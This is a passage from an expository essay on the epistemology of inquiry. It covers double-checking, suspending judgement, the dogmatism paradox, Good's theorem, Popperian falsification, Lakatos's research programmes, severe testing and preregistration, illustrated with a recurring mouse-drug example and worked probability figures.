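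### Replicating a result and checking a lock

Suppose Marta believes that the drugged mice lived longer, and repeats the experiment. Friedman's verdict would depend on why she repeats it. If Marta wants to convince sceptical colleagues, she is gathering evidence without inquiring into the question herself. Or she may be asking a slightly different question, such as whether the effect occurs in another breed. But if she wants to know whether the original result was right, Friedman thinks she should suspend judgement until the replication is finished. Friedman adds that people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, which was Clifford's worry about the shipowner's inspection.

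Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?* (2024), thinks that scientists can rationally test a result they already know. In her example, Carla's team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain dense bodies. They check again with an electron microscope, which relies on different physical processes. If the first method had a hidden fault, the second would probably not share it, so the team's belief becomes better justified and less exposed to error. On Woodard's view, the researchers are seeking something beyond knowledge and can get it without giving up what they know.

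She also describes two students in a mathematics exam. Alysha, who prepared thoroughly, finishes early and checks her answers, while Brad has no time to check his. If checking an answer meant giving up knowledge of it, Alysha would temporarily know less than Brad because she was more careful. This is an awkward result, though Friedman could reply that a brief loss of knowledge does not matter much if it leads to something better.

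Friedman could fall back on her weaker claim from 2017, that inquiring into something one knows is inappropriate in some respect but might be appropriate in others. But if Carla does everything else well, it is hard to see what she would gain by suspending judgement first. Suspending judgement might help if her belief made her misread the images, but then the fault would lie in the misreading. She could prevent much of that misreading, and keep her belief, by hiding the sample labels from herself.

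Checking a lock raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In Woodard's example, Deming knows that she locked her door but walks back and tries it to be sure. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, accepts that a single check like this can be rational. Deming believes the door is locked, suspends judgement, tries the handle and then believes it again. Friedman thinks the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing or suspending, so on this view Deming makes no mistake at any stage.

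A person who keeps going back to check, however, must suspend judgement each time. Friedman argues that if every check improves her evidence, the evidence eventually becomes too good to justify suspending judgement, and she can then check again only by suspending without justification. Her mistake is asking the question again, since she would do nothing wrong if a neighbour happened to call and say that the door was locked.

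Friedman cannot say exactly when evidence becomes this good, but suggests it may be when a person knows the answer and is fully aware that she knows it. This would count against Deming if she is aware that she knows the door is locked and only wants to be sure. A simpler objection to the twentieth check is that it takes time and tells her almost nothing. Friedman recognises this practical problem but thinks there is a further fault.

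Other philosophers have tried to explain double-checking in ways that need not involve giving up knowledge:

- Arianna Falbo, in *Inquiring Minds Want to Improve* (2023), holds that inquiry aims at improving one's epistemic position. A surgeon who knows from the file that she must remove the left kidney can improve her position by reading the file again.
- Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, keeps knowledge as the aim. A person who double-checks is making sure that she has knowledge, and it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved.
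- Brian Weatherson, in a chapter on inquiry, argues that an inquirer may deliberately set aside some things she knows, depending on what she wants the inquiry to do.

Weatherson's proposal suits replication best. Marta can keep believing her result without using it as a premise when she analyses the new data. If she relied on it there, the second experiment would not independently test the first. She can still use the result as a premise in her other work. The replication seems to require only that she separate what she believes from what she accepts.

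Friedman still has defenders on the main point. Flamini, in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*, finds it debatable whether the leading cases against her show people inquiring into a question without being neutral about it. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* proposes that people are sometimes required, and not only permitted, to double-check. For example, if Marta learns that she had a fever when she did the statistics, she has good reason to redo them, even though she has no new evidence about mice.

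### Suspending judgement without inquiring

Friedman's other claim, that anyone who suspends judgement is inquiring, has met at least as much resistance. In *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, Archer (2019) describes a person who is agnostic because her evidence is insufficient and who decides not to inquire because she thinks nobody can answer the question. A historian might take this attitude to a king's last words if no witness wrote them down. Archer argues that such a person can exist and that she does nothing wrong.

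Michal Masny also criticised the claim in *Friedman on Suspended Judgment* (2020). He tentatively proposed that a person suspends judgement on a proposition when she neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes this about herself, and intends to make up her mind. Archer's historian is a problem for this account too, because she can hardly intend to answer a question she thinks is unanswerable.

McGrath objects with the case of a man who must judge whether a colleague should lose his job. Better evidence will arrive next week, and the man fears that he will make up his mind too soon, so he makes himself lose all curiosity about the matter until then. McGrath thinks the man is still suspending judgement.

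In their published debate, Friedman replies to McGrath that a person can be curious about a question all her life without ever looking into it, and can suspend judgement about it in the same way. The historian therefore counts as suspending judgement, as long as she would still like to know what the king said. Friedman argues that someone with no interest in the answer is not suspending judgement and merely lacks an opinion. The same would be true of McGrath's character if a genie removed all his interest in the case.

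The reply is consistent, but it makes suspending judgement depend, surprisingly, on interest. Suppose the historian weighs all the evidence, concludes that it does not decide the matter, and then gets bored. On Friedman's view she is no longer suspending judgement, though she would still give the same answer for the same reasons if asked. It seems more natural to say that she has lost her curiosity but kept her neutral verdict.

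In the same debate Friedman withdrew part of her earlier argument. She had used the example of a reader interrupted by a plumber to show that someone can consider a question without suspending judgement about it. She now thinks that anyone who has begun to wonder about a question is already suspending judgement. Before that, people typically go through a short stage of making sure they understand the question and searching their memories for the answer. They suspend judgement and begin to inquire only when they don't find the answer and decide to look for it.

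### Conclusions reached midway

Researchers often reach conclusions in the middle of an inquiry. After reading the records from three cages out of ten, Joost may think that the drug is probably working, so he is no longer neutral even though he hasn't finished. Friedman can describe him as having a credence, but Julia Staffel offers an account designed for such cases. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023), she distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people form while reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which they form as the conclusion of that reasoning.

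Staffel holds that different standards apply to transitional and terminal attitudes. Joost's view after three cages can be reasonable for that stage. But it would be a poor terminal attitude, because he has seven more cages to read, and he would be wrong to announce it as his finding. So a scientist may favour an answer before the inquiry ends without committing herself too early, provided she treats that answer as provisional.

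Staffel uses the distinction to explain how someone should respond to evidence that she has reasoned badly. On Staffel's view, once Marta learns about her fever and the statistics, she is no longer justified in holding her result as a conclusion, but she may be justified in holding it as a transitional attitude while she rechecks. The doubt "unmoors" the attitude but may not change its content.

This describes replication better than suspending judgement does, since Marta usually still has a view about how the replication will turn out. Scientists can have terminal attitudes even if every scientific conclusion is provisional, because a person can finish reasoning about a question without promising never to return to it. Peirce's scientist, for example, has finished with an established truth for the time being.

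### The dogmatism paradox

Allowing people to reopen questions does not yet show that they should listen to contrary evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke devised an argument that they need not, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973). Suppose Marta knows that the drug slows ageing. Then:

1. Marta knows that the drug slows ageing.
2. Evidence against something true is misleading.
3. So Marta knows that any evidence against the drug explanation is misleading.
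4. A person should disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So Marta should disregard any future evidence against the drug explanation.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, since it would let people ignore all objections to whatever they know. Harman replied that knowledge can be lost. Marta may know on Monday that the drug works, but on Tuesday a report from the second laboratory may give her enough reason for doubt that she no longer knows it. She then no longer knows that the report is misleading either, so step 4 does not apply to her, and her earlier knowledge does not entitle her to disregard the report.

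Some figures from the mouse laboratory show why. Suppose Marta starts with Joost's credence of 0.9 in the drug explanation and uses his probabilities for a contrary report, 0.08 if the drug explanation is true and 0.8 if the appetite explanation is. The claim "either no contrary report will arrive, or it will be misleading" is false only if the report arrives and the appetite explanation is true, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. So on Monday she can give the claim a credence of 0.92. But if the report arrives, her credence in the drug explanation falls to about 0.47, and so does her credence that the report is misleading. The philosopher Roy Sorensen called this kind of conditional knowledge "junk knowledge", because a person loses it as soon as she is in a position to use it.

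The reply leaves a problem about Monday, when Marta still knows that the drug works. She may lose a true belief if she reads the report, and she will keep it if she throws the report away unopened. A friend of Peirce's reasoned the same way when begging him not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed Peirce's opinion on free trade. The friend pointed out that Peirce admitted free trade was the true doctrine, and added, "you do not wish to believe what is not true".

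Peirce thought that this method, which he called tenacity, usually fails because people meet others who disagree and begin to doubt their own beliefs. He would not call a person who managed it irrational, since such a person does not aim to be rational. Philosophers who think that inquiry aims at knowledge need to say more, because their view threatens to require people to avoid evidence about questions whose answers they know. Sam Carter and John Hawthorne show this in *Dogmatism and Inquiry* (2024) and look for a way to avoid the result.

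### What free evidence is worth

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that bears on Marta's unopened report. He showed that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers a person's expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The proof is short. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a once the evidence has turned out to be e. If she chooses now, she must pick one option for all results, and the best she can get is

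max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e).

If she looks first, she can pick the best option for each result, and she expects

Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e).

For every possible result e, the option that is best given e is at least as good, given e, as the one a scientist would have picked without looking. Averaged over the possible results, the expected value of choosing after looking is therefore at least as high as that of choosing without looking. It is higher only if some possible result would lead her to a better choice.

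Suppose Joost must decide whether to start an expensive trial in monkeys. The trial is worth 10 units if the drug explanation is true and −20 if the appetite explanation is true, while shelving the drug is worth 0. If his credence in the drug explanation is 0.9, starting the trial has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so he should start.

He could first have someone run the small-rations experiment. If the result goes against the drug explanation, his credence in that explanation falls to 0.47, the trial has a negative expected utility, and he shelves it. If the result favours the drug explanation, he starts the trial. His credence is 0.828 that the drug explanation is true and the result favours it, and 0.02 that the appetite explanation is true and the result still favours the drug explanation. The expected utility of running the experiment first is therefore 0.828 × 10 −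 0.02 × 20 = 7.88, which makes the experiment worth 0.88 units to him. If running it would lose him nothing, he should have it run, but if it would lose him 1 unit, he should start the trial without it.

| Credence in the drug explanation | Loss if the trial is a mistake | What the experiment is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 7.1 |

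The experiment is worth nothing in the third row because Joost would start the trial whatever it showed. So he can rationally stop inquiring even though his credence is below 1 and he could get more evidence. In the last row his credence is the same, but a mistake would be fifty times as bad, perhaps because the trial is now in people. He would shelve the drug without the experiment, but start the trial if the experiment gave a good result.

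Good's theorem is about choosing between options, but Friedman notes that several philosophers have argued for a similar result about belief, namely that gathering evidence cannot lower the expected accuracy of a person's opinions. This need not conflict with her objection to endless checking, because she objects to asking the question, not to receiving the evidence.

### Stopping and refusing to reopen

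Good's result answers the Monday version of the paradox if knowing something does not require being certain of it. With a credence of 0.9, Marta should expect to do at least as well by reading the report as by throwing it away, provided that reading costs nothing and she expects to respond by Bayes' rule. If she is certain of the drug explanation, she should expect reading to make no difference. Either way, she has no reason to protect her belief from the report unless she expects to respond to it badly, or cares about keeping the belief for its own sake. (Levi's certainties, which a person can revise, do not fit this argument neatly, because she gives them up by a separate judgement.)

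Peirce's friend did expect to respond badly to opposing arguments. He told Peirce that he was no special student of political economy and that fallacious arguments might easily deceive him. This worry is more respectable than the one behind the paradox, and it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Someone who cannot tell a sound argument from a fallacious one may do worse after reading a partisan newspaper. But the same weakness casts doubt on how he came to believe in free trade, so it gives him a reason to consult someone better informed rather than a reason to be confident.

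The theorem also assumes that one person is choosing for herself. It does not show that a research group does best when all its members respond to all the evidence, and in some models a group does better when some members ignore it.

A person can therefore stop inquiring and still be willing to reopen the question. Joost stops because another experiment would take more effort than it is worth to him. If the second laboratory sends him its results unasked, he should read them, because that takes little effort. If someone proposes giving the drug to people, more is at stake, and he should consider running the experiment himself. Someone who refused to reopen the question would do neither, however little effort it took or however much was at stake.

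Not attending to evidence can also look like refusing to consider it. Friedman (2020) argues in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* that anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means, which often include ignoring evidence about everything else. She sees a tension between this and the usual view that a person is always permitted to believe what excellent evidence supports. When Marta moves to her project on sleep, she can leave papers on ageing unread for months without being dogmatic about ageing, as long as she does not throw them away because of what they might show.

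The two are harder to tell apart when evidence arrives in small pieces. At a credence of 0.99, with a loss of 20 at stake, one more experiment is worth nothing to Joost, because he would start the monkey trial even after a bad result. But two bad results in a row would bring him to about even odds, and he would shelve the drug. Planning to run the experiment, and to repeat it if the first result is bad, is worth about 0.065 units before costs. If each experiment costs 0.05, the plan is just worth carrying out, since he will probably need only one. If he considers each experiment separately, however, he will turn down every one. Each refusal would look like a sensible decision to stop, but he could go on refusing for years while inexpensive experiments would have changed his mind.

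## Falsification and the duty to say what would refute you

Joost could go on refusing cheap experiments for years because nobody made him say which results would lead him to shelve the drug. Popper thought that scientists should say this before they test a theory. This requires more than a willingness to reopen questions, and it is part of an account of science in which credences have no role.

### Popper on refuting and corroborating

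Popper (1962), in *Science*, traces his view to Vienna in 1919, when several of his friends admired the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler and saw confirmations of them everywhere. Popper once told Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, about a child whose case did not seem to fit his theory. Adler explained it at once without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He noticed that Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain, with equal ease, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

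Albert Einstein's theory of gravity made a risky prediction, which these theories did not. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift in photographs of the 1919 eclipse. If the photographs had not shown it, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

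Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives the logical reason for preferring refutations. Let L be the law that the drug lengthens life in every breed of mouse. L does not follow from any number of successful tests, because the next breed might be different. But one breed can refute it:

1. If L is true, drugged mice of this breed live longer than undrugged ones.
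2. They do not live longer.
3. So L is false.

Popper admits that step 2 could be mistaken, because every observation depends on theories that may be wrong. The asymmetry is purely logical, in that the observations a scientist accepts can contradict a universal law but can never entail it.

Popper calls a theory that has survived severe tests corroborated, but denies that this makes it true or even probable. One of his reasons is that justifying such a probability leads to a regress. To argue from past results to the probability of a law, a scientist needs the principle that past results are a guide to future ones, and experience can support that principle only if she already relies on it. His other reason is that probable theories have little content. L rules out more than the claim that the drug works in at least one breed, which makes L both less probable and more interesting.

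He proposed several formulas for the degree of corroboration. In one, the score of a theory t on evidence e is

C(t, e) = [P(e | t) − P(e)] / [P(e | t) + P(e)] × [1 + P(t) × P(t | e)].

A theory t scores highest on evidence equivalent to t itself. Then P(e | t) and P(t | e) are both 1 and P(e) equals P(t), so the formula reduces to 1 − P(t). The maximum score is therefore 0.9 for a bold theory with a starting probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 for a cautious theory that starts at 0.9. Popper doubted that any formula could capture the idea fully, because the evidence must also come from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

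Popper thought a test was serious only if scientists agreed beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Lakatos summarised Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as specifying precisely what would make one give up one's position. Popper did not object to accepting a well-tested theory tentatively or relying on it in practice, and he thought some dogmatism useful. But in his view, someone who defends a theory without being able to say what would count against it is no longer doing science.

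### One result, two kinds of openness

Suppose Marta adopts Popper's rule before the second laboratory reports on its small-rations experiment. She writes that she will give up the drug explanation if the undrugged mice live as long as the drugged ones. Joost writes nothing and will update his beliefs when the results arrive.

If the result is bad, Joost's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.47, and Marta drops the explanation. If the result is good, his credence rises a little, while Marta says only that the explanation has passed a test, and she looks for another test it might fail.

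Even if the drug explanation were true, a bad result would turn up 8 times in 100, and her rule would then make her abandon the explanation. But the rule guards against a stubbornness that Cromwell's rule allows, because even a researcher with enormous starting odds has to name a result that would make her give up her conclusion.

Popper's claim that evidence never makes a law probable is harder to accept. Suppose Ruth gives L a credence of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over the possible proportions of breeds in which the drug works. If L is false, the probability of n successes in a row, given that even spread, is 1/(n + 1), so after n successes her odds on L are (n + 1) to 99. She reaches even odds after 98 breeds and 5 to 1 after 494.

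Popper could fairly ask where the 0.01 came from, since no experiment led Ruth to reserve any credence for L. If she had spread all her credence evenly, L would have had a credence of 0, like the endless run of heads. But Popper's own view makes it hard to say why anyone should expect a well-corroborated drug to work on the next mouse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos eventually urged Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle connecting success in tests with closeness to the truth.

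### Neptune and Vulcan

Marta's promise also assumes that a bad result would count against the drug explanation and not something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. If a theory T and assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on together imply an observation that does not appear, it follows only that T or at least one of the assumptions is false.

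Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Isaac Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked where Le Verrier told them to and found Neptune.

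In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point at which its orbit comes closest to the sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Later astronomers put the difference at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet there, which became known as Vulcan, but searches over the following decades failed to confirm it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the motion without an extra planet.

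Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption, so he argued that scientific method should forbid merely ad hoc rescues. This rules out simply declaring Mercury an exception to the law of gravity. But it allows proposing both Neptune and Vulcan, because astronomers could look for either planet. The same person proposed both by the same reasoning, and Popper's rule could not have shown him beforehand that the law of gravity was at fault in the second case.

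A Bayesian can say more about how far a failed prediction should count against a theory and how far against the assumptions used with it. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.95 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the assumption that there is no unseen planet nearby, and treats them as independent. The probability that both are true is 0.57. A failed prediction rules out that combination. If the failure is equally probable under each of the other three, her credence in the theory falls to 0.38/0.43, or about 0.88. If she then searches for the planet, with a 90% chance of finding it if it exists, and finds nothing, her credence in the theory falls further.

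| | Before the failed prediction | After it | After the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory is true | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| There is no unseen planet | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

At first the failed prediction counts mainly against the weaker assumption, and it threatens the theory only once the search for a planet has failed. This fits the history fairly well, although real astronomers had other options, such as dust near the sun. An astronomer who started with a credence of 0.999 in the theory would still have a credence of 0.98 after the search. The Bayesian answer therefore depends on starting credences, which competent astronomers may not share, but it explains why it was reasonable to look for a planet before giving up the theory of gravity.

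### Lakatos's hard core

Lakatos thought it was a mistake to judge theories one at a time. He proposed judging research programmes instead. Each programme has a hard core that its members agree to protect and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they may change. For Newton's followers, the core was the laws of motion and gravity, and the belt included the list of known planets and the theories behind their telescopes. When a prediction failed, they changed something in the belt.

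Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays from its predicted orbit, so Newtonians propose that a small unseen planet is disturbing it and build a bigger telescope to look for it. When they find nothing, they propose that a cloud of dust is hiding it and send a satellite to check. If the satellite detects no dust, they question its instruments. Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, because each step predicts something new that an instrument could find, though Popper might see it as a string of excuses.

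Lakatos called a programme progressive if each version predicts more than the one before and some of the new predictions come true at least occasionally. A programme is degenerating if its members only patch it or its new predictions keep failing. By this standard, the Newtonian programme succeeded when it predicted Neptune and failed when it predicted Vulcan, but that one failure did not make it degenerate. He also held that nobody should eliminate a theory until a better one is available, since every theory has known counterexamples from the start.

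Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit was a problem for Lakatos because he at first counted only previously unknown facts as new, and astronomers had known about the anomaly in the orbit for more than fifty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar under which a known fact can also count if the programme's core was not designed to explain it. This is a sensible repair, but it means that how much the evidence supports a theory depends partly on how someone built the theory.

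His best case for patience is that of the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements of chlorine kept giving about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities and spent decades improving their purification methods, while other chemists gave up. In the twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school recognised that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Chemists had wrongly assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements.

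Lakatos concluded that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. That goes further than the case allows, because he chose it knowing how it ended. Researchers who spent decades blaming impurities for the failures of a false theory are less likely to appear in a history of chemistry, and someone in 1860 could not easily tell whether she was one of them.

Lakatos allows a lot of commitment, but mostly in pursuit and acceptance. A Newtonian need not be certain of the law of gravity, or even believe it, to refuse to blame it for any particular failure. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, which his laws ruled out, and then worked through a series of more realistic models. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

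### No moment to quit

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards either condemn too much or forbid nothing. If they required scientists to leave degenerating programmes, they would end some that might have recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter Urbach, who argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the attempt to explain differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of massive differences in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

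Lakatos held that scientists may keep working on a research programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. He said that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes rather than to advise scientists. Feyerabend replied that if standards never require anyone to stop, they are hardly different from "anything goes". He compared them to a police force that may call people criminals but may not arrest them. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing a reply, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain none.

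The objection is right that Lakatos doesn't say when to quit a programme, but his standard can still be useful. A funder could reduce a degenerating programme's share of the money each year without closing it. Individual researchers can also find a stopping point if they are willing to use credences. Tom, who faced stakes of 100 units against 20, should switch when his credence c in the drug explanation falls below 1/6, because 100c is then less than 20(1 − c). This threshold depends on his estimates, but it is definite enough to write down beforehand. Neither Popper nor Lakatos could use this method, because neither thought that science should assign probabilities to theories.

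### Severe tests

Popper required a test to be a serious attempt at refutation, which sounds like a condition on the scientist's sincerity. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, replaced this with a condition on the test itself. As Gelman and Shalizi (2010) summarise her idea in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, a claim has passed a severe test if the test had a high probability of detecting an error in the claim, had there been one.

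Suppose that undrugged mice live 100 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 20 weeks, and that 100 drugged mice live 110 weeks on average. The standard error of the drugged group's average is 20/√100, or 2 weeks. Consider the claim that the drug lengthens life by more than 5 weeks. If the claim is false, the true gain is at most 5 weeks. Even if it were exactly 5, the observed gain would be below 10 with a probability of 0.994, because 10 is 2.5 standard errors above 5. So if the claim were false, the experiment would almost certainly have given a less favourable result. With only 4 drugged mice, the standard error would be 10 weeks, and the same observed gain would be much weaker evidence for the claim.

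| Claim about the true gain | Severity with 100 mice | Severity with 4 mice |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 weeks | above 0.999 | 0.84 |
| More than 5 weeks | 0.994 | 0.69 |
| More than 9 weeks | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| More than 12 weeks | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The table also shows that with 100 mice, a scientist has good evidence for a gain of more than 5 weeks but poor evidence for a gain of more than 9. This doesn't test the drug explanation against the appetite explanation, since mice that merely ate less would also have lived longer. The small-rations experiment does, because if the appetite explanation is true, the result will go against the drug with a probability of 0.8. A result in the drug's favor therefore gives the drug explanation a severity of 0.8 against that rival.

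Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, and many Bayesians think it leaves out how probable the claim was before the test. Suppose a company tests 1,000 compounds, of which only 10 work. The test passes 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 5 per cent of those that do not. About 8 working compounds and 50 useless ones pass, so a compound that passes has only about a 14 per cent chance of working, even though the test catches 95 per cent of the useless ones. A defender of severity can reply that the question was how well the test probed this compound, not how many others work. That is a reasonable way to judge an experiment, but a patient deciding whether to take the compound should also want to know how few of the compounds tested work.

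### Fitting a model, then trying to break it

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi combine Bayesian updating with attempts at refutation. They think Bayesian methods work well within a model but cannot show what is wrong with it. An ideal Bayesian can come to believe only what her starting credences allowed for, so the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known". They add that every model used in social science is false.

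In their method, the statistician fits a model by Bayes' rule, then uses it to simulate new data of the same size and shape as the real data. She compares the two, and if the real data have a feature that the simulations almost never reproduce, she looks for the faulty assumption and changes the model.

Suppose Ruth's machine prints fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s. Her model assumes that the digits are independent and that the proportion of 1s is fixed but unknown. Using Bayes' rule, she estimates a proportion near one half, but this doesn't reveal a problem because the model ignores the order of the digits. Yet sequences simulated from the fitted model switch between 0 and 1 about fifty times, while the machine's sequence switches once.

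Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. When they plotted its predictions against the survey answers, the model fitted badly. A second model let the effect of income vary by state, and showed that the voting gap between rich and poor people is much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. That model also failed after the 2008 election, particularly for separate ethnic groups, and they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

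Gelman and Shalizi treat starting credences as assumptions to test along with the rest of the model. They also reject models without having a replacement, which puts them closer to Popper than to Lakatos. They point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing" (2019)*, a collection of reviews, notes that Gelman regards his approach as essentially in Mayo's tradition, although she and Shalizi both have anti-Bayesian leanings.

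A Bayesian can reply that Ruth rejects her model only because she has a rival in mind. Every particular sequence of 100 digits is extremely improbable on her model, including those that look random. She counts switches because she suspects that the machine prints in blocks, and she could have given that idea a credence of 0.001 from the start. If the machine prints one block of each digit and changes over at a random point, the sequence has a probability of 1/198, and Bayes' rule gives the block model odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1. On this view, her check is a quick way to make a comparison that a more careful Bayesian would make explicitly.

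The reply works when someone has thought of the rival, but Gelman and Shalizi argue that statisticians often have not. They add that including a hypothesis called "none of the above" does not help, because nobody can say how probable it makes the data. If Ruth thinks of blocks only after seeing them, she has to decide what credence the idea would have deserved beforehand. The check can show her that she should look for a new explanation, which updating cannot do, though updating is still the better guide once she has one.

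### Preregistration

Preregistration is the closest thing in current science to a formal version of Popper's duty. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states their hypothesis, sample size, measurements and method of analysis. Some journals also offer registered reports, where they review the plan and agree to publish the paper whatever the result.

Saying in advance what would refute you protects the severity of a test. Suppose Joost tests a drug that does nothing. He measures 20 independent outcomes, such as weight, grip strength and eyesight, and tests each at the 5 per cent level. The chance that at least one appears to show an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If he reports only that one, readers will think his procedure had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a useless drug, when it had a 36 per cent chance. A plan that names one outcome stops him from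 doing this unnoticed.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. About 96 per cent of the ordinary papers supported the first hypothesis they tested, against 44 per cent of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

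Preregistering a prediction does not make it risky. Marta could preregister that drugged mice will live longer, which the appetite explanation also predicts. Nor does preregistering oblige her to give anything up. Most plans state what result would support the hypothesis, but few state what the researchers will stop believing or working on if it fails. A Bayesian may add that the same data support a hypothesis equally whether someone wrote it down before or after collecting them, as long as readers see all the data. But readers seldom see all the data, and they can use a plan to find out what is missing.

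The Duhem problem remains. If the result goes against her, Marta can still say that the second laboratory used an unusually healthy breed. One remedy is for opponents to write the plan together, as in the Cogitate experiment on theories of consciousness. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, welcomes a 2025 article by Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams which argues that each side in such a team has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. Marta and the second laboratory could agree on the breed, the rations and the measurements before they start, so that neither side could blame them later. But if an unexpected infection broke out in the cages, they would still have to argue about what the result meant.

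## Whether scientific progress needs committed researchers

Severe tests and preregistered plans suit a theory that already makes definite predictions. Many new theories do not, and some seem to contradict facts that everyone accepts. Several philosophers have argued that such theories survive only because some scientists are stubborn about them. Put together, their argument is:

1. A new theory starts out weak. It explains little, and some known facts seem to refute it.
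2. Turning it into a good theory takes years of work.
3. Only people who are convinced that the theory is true will do that work.
4. So if nobody's conviction ever ran ahead of the evidence, scientists would abandon good new theories along with the bad ones.
5. So science needs some people whose conviction runs ahead of the evidence.

If this is right, Joost, who matches his credences to the evidence, depends on less careful people to give him theories worth assessing.

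### Kuhn, Feyerabend and Popper on dogmatism

Thomas Kuhn (1963), in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, argued that preconception and resistance to new ideas are normal in mature sciences, and that research benefits from them. Students learn one way of doing their science from textbooks. Because they are committed to it, they know which problems are worth solving and what results to expect, so they notice when a result doesn't fit. For example, the small deviations in Uranus's orbit that led to the discovery of Neptune puzzled astronomers only because they trusted Newton's theory enough to calculate the orbit precisely.

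That is a defence of commitment to an established theory. Kuhn came closer to the argument above in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he considered scientists who adopt a new approach early. They know that the old approach has failed to solve a few problems, but the new one has not yet solved most of the problems it faces. He wrote that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith."

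In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Paul Feyerabend advised scientists to choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and to stick to it even when it runs into considerable difficulties. He called this the principle of tenacity. He reasoned that a difficulty may come from a mistaken observation or background assumption, and disappear when someone corrects the mistake. In *Against Method* (1975) he used the example of Galileo, who defended Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. Opponents pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the Earth turned, they said, the tower would move on while the stone fell. At Pisa the ground moves about 336 metres a second, so by their reasoning a stone that fell for three seconds should land about a kilometre from the tower. This was a good objection until physicists understood that the stone shares the tower's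 motion.

Feyerabend paired tenacity with a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should develop rivals even to well-confirmed theories. Without proliferation, tenacity would mostly protect whichever theory came first.

In *The Rationality of Scientific Revolutions*, Popper (1975) agreed that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". He thought that competing theories never have to show how much they can explain unless someone tenaciously defends the old ones. But he also called intolerant dogmatism one of the main obstacles to science.

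Feyerabend and Popper wanted people to stick to a theory and defend it, which someone could do while thinking the theory probably false. Only Kuhn's remark about faith supports the claim that the work requires conviction. That is a claim about psychology, so he needed evidence about actual scientists.

### Continental drift and the moon rocks

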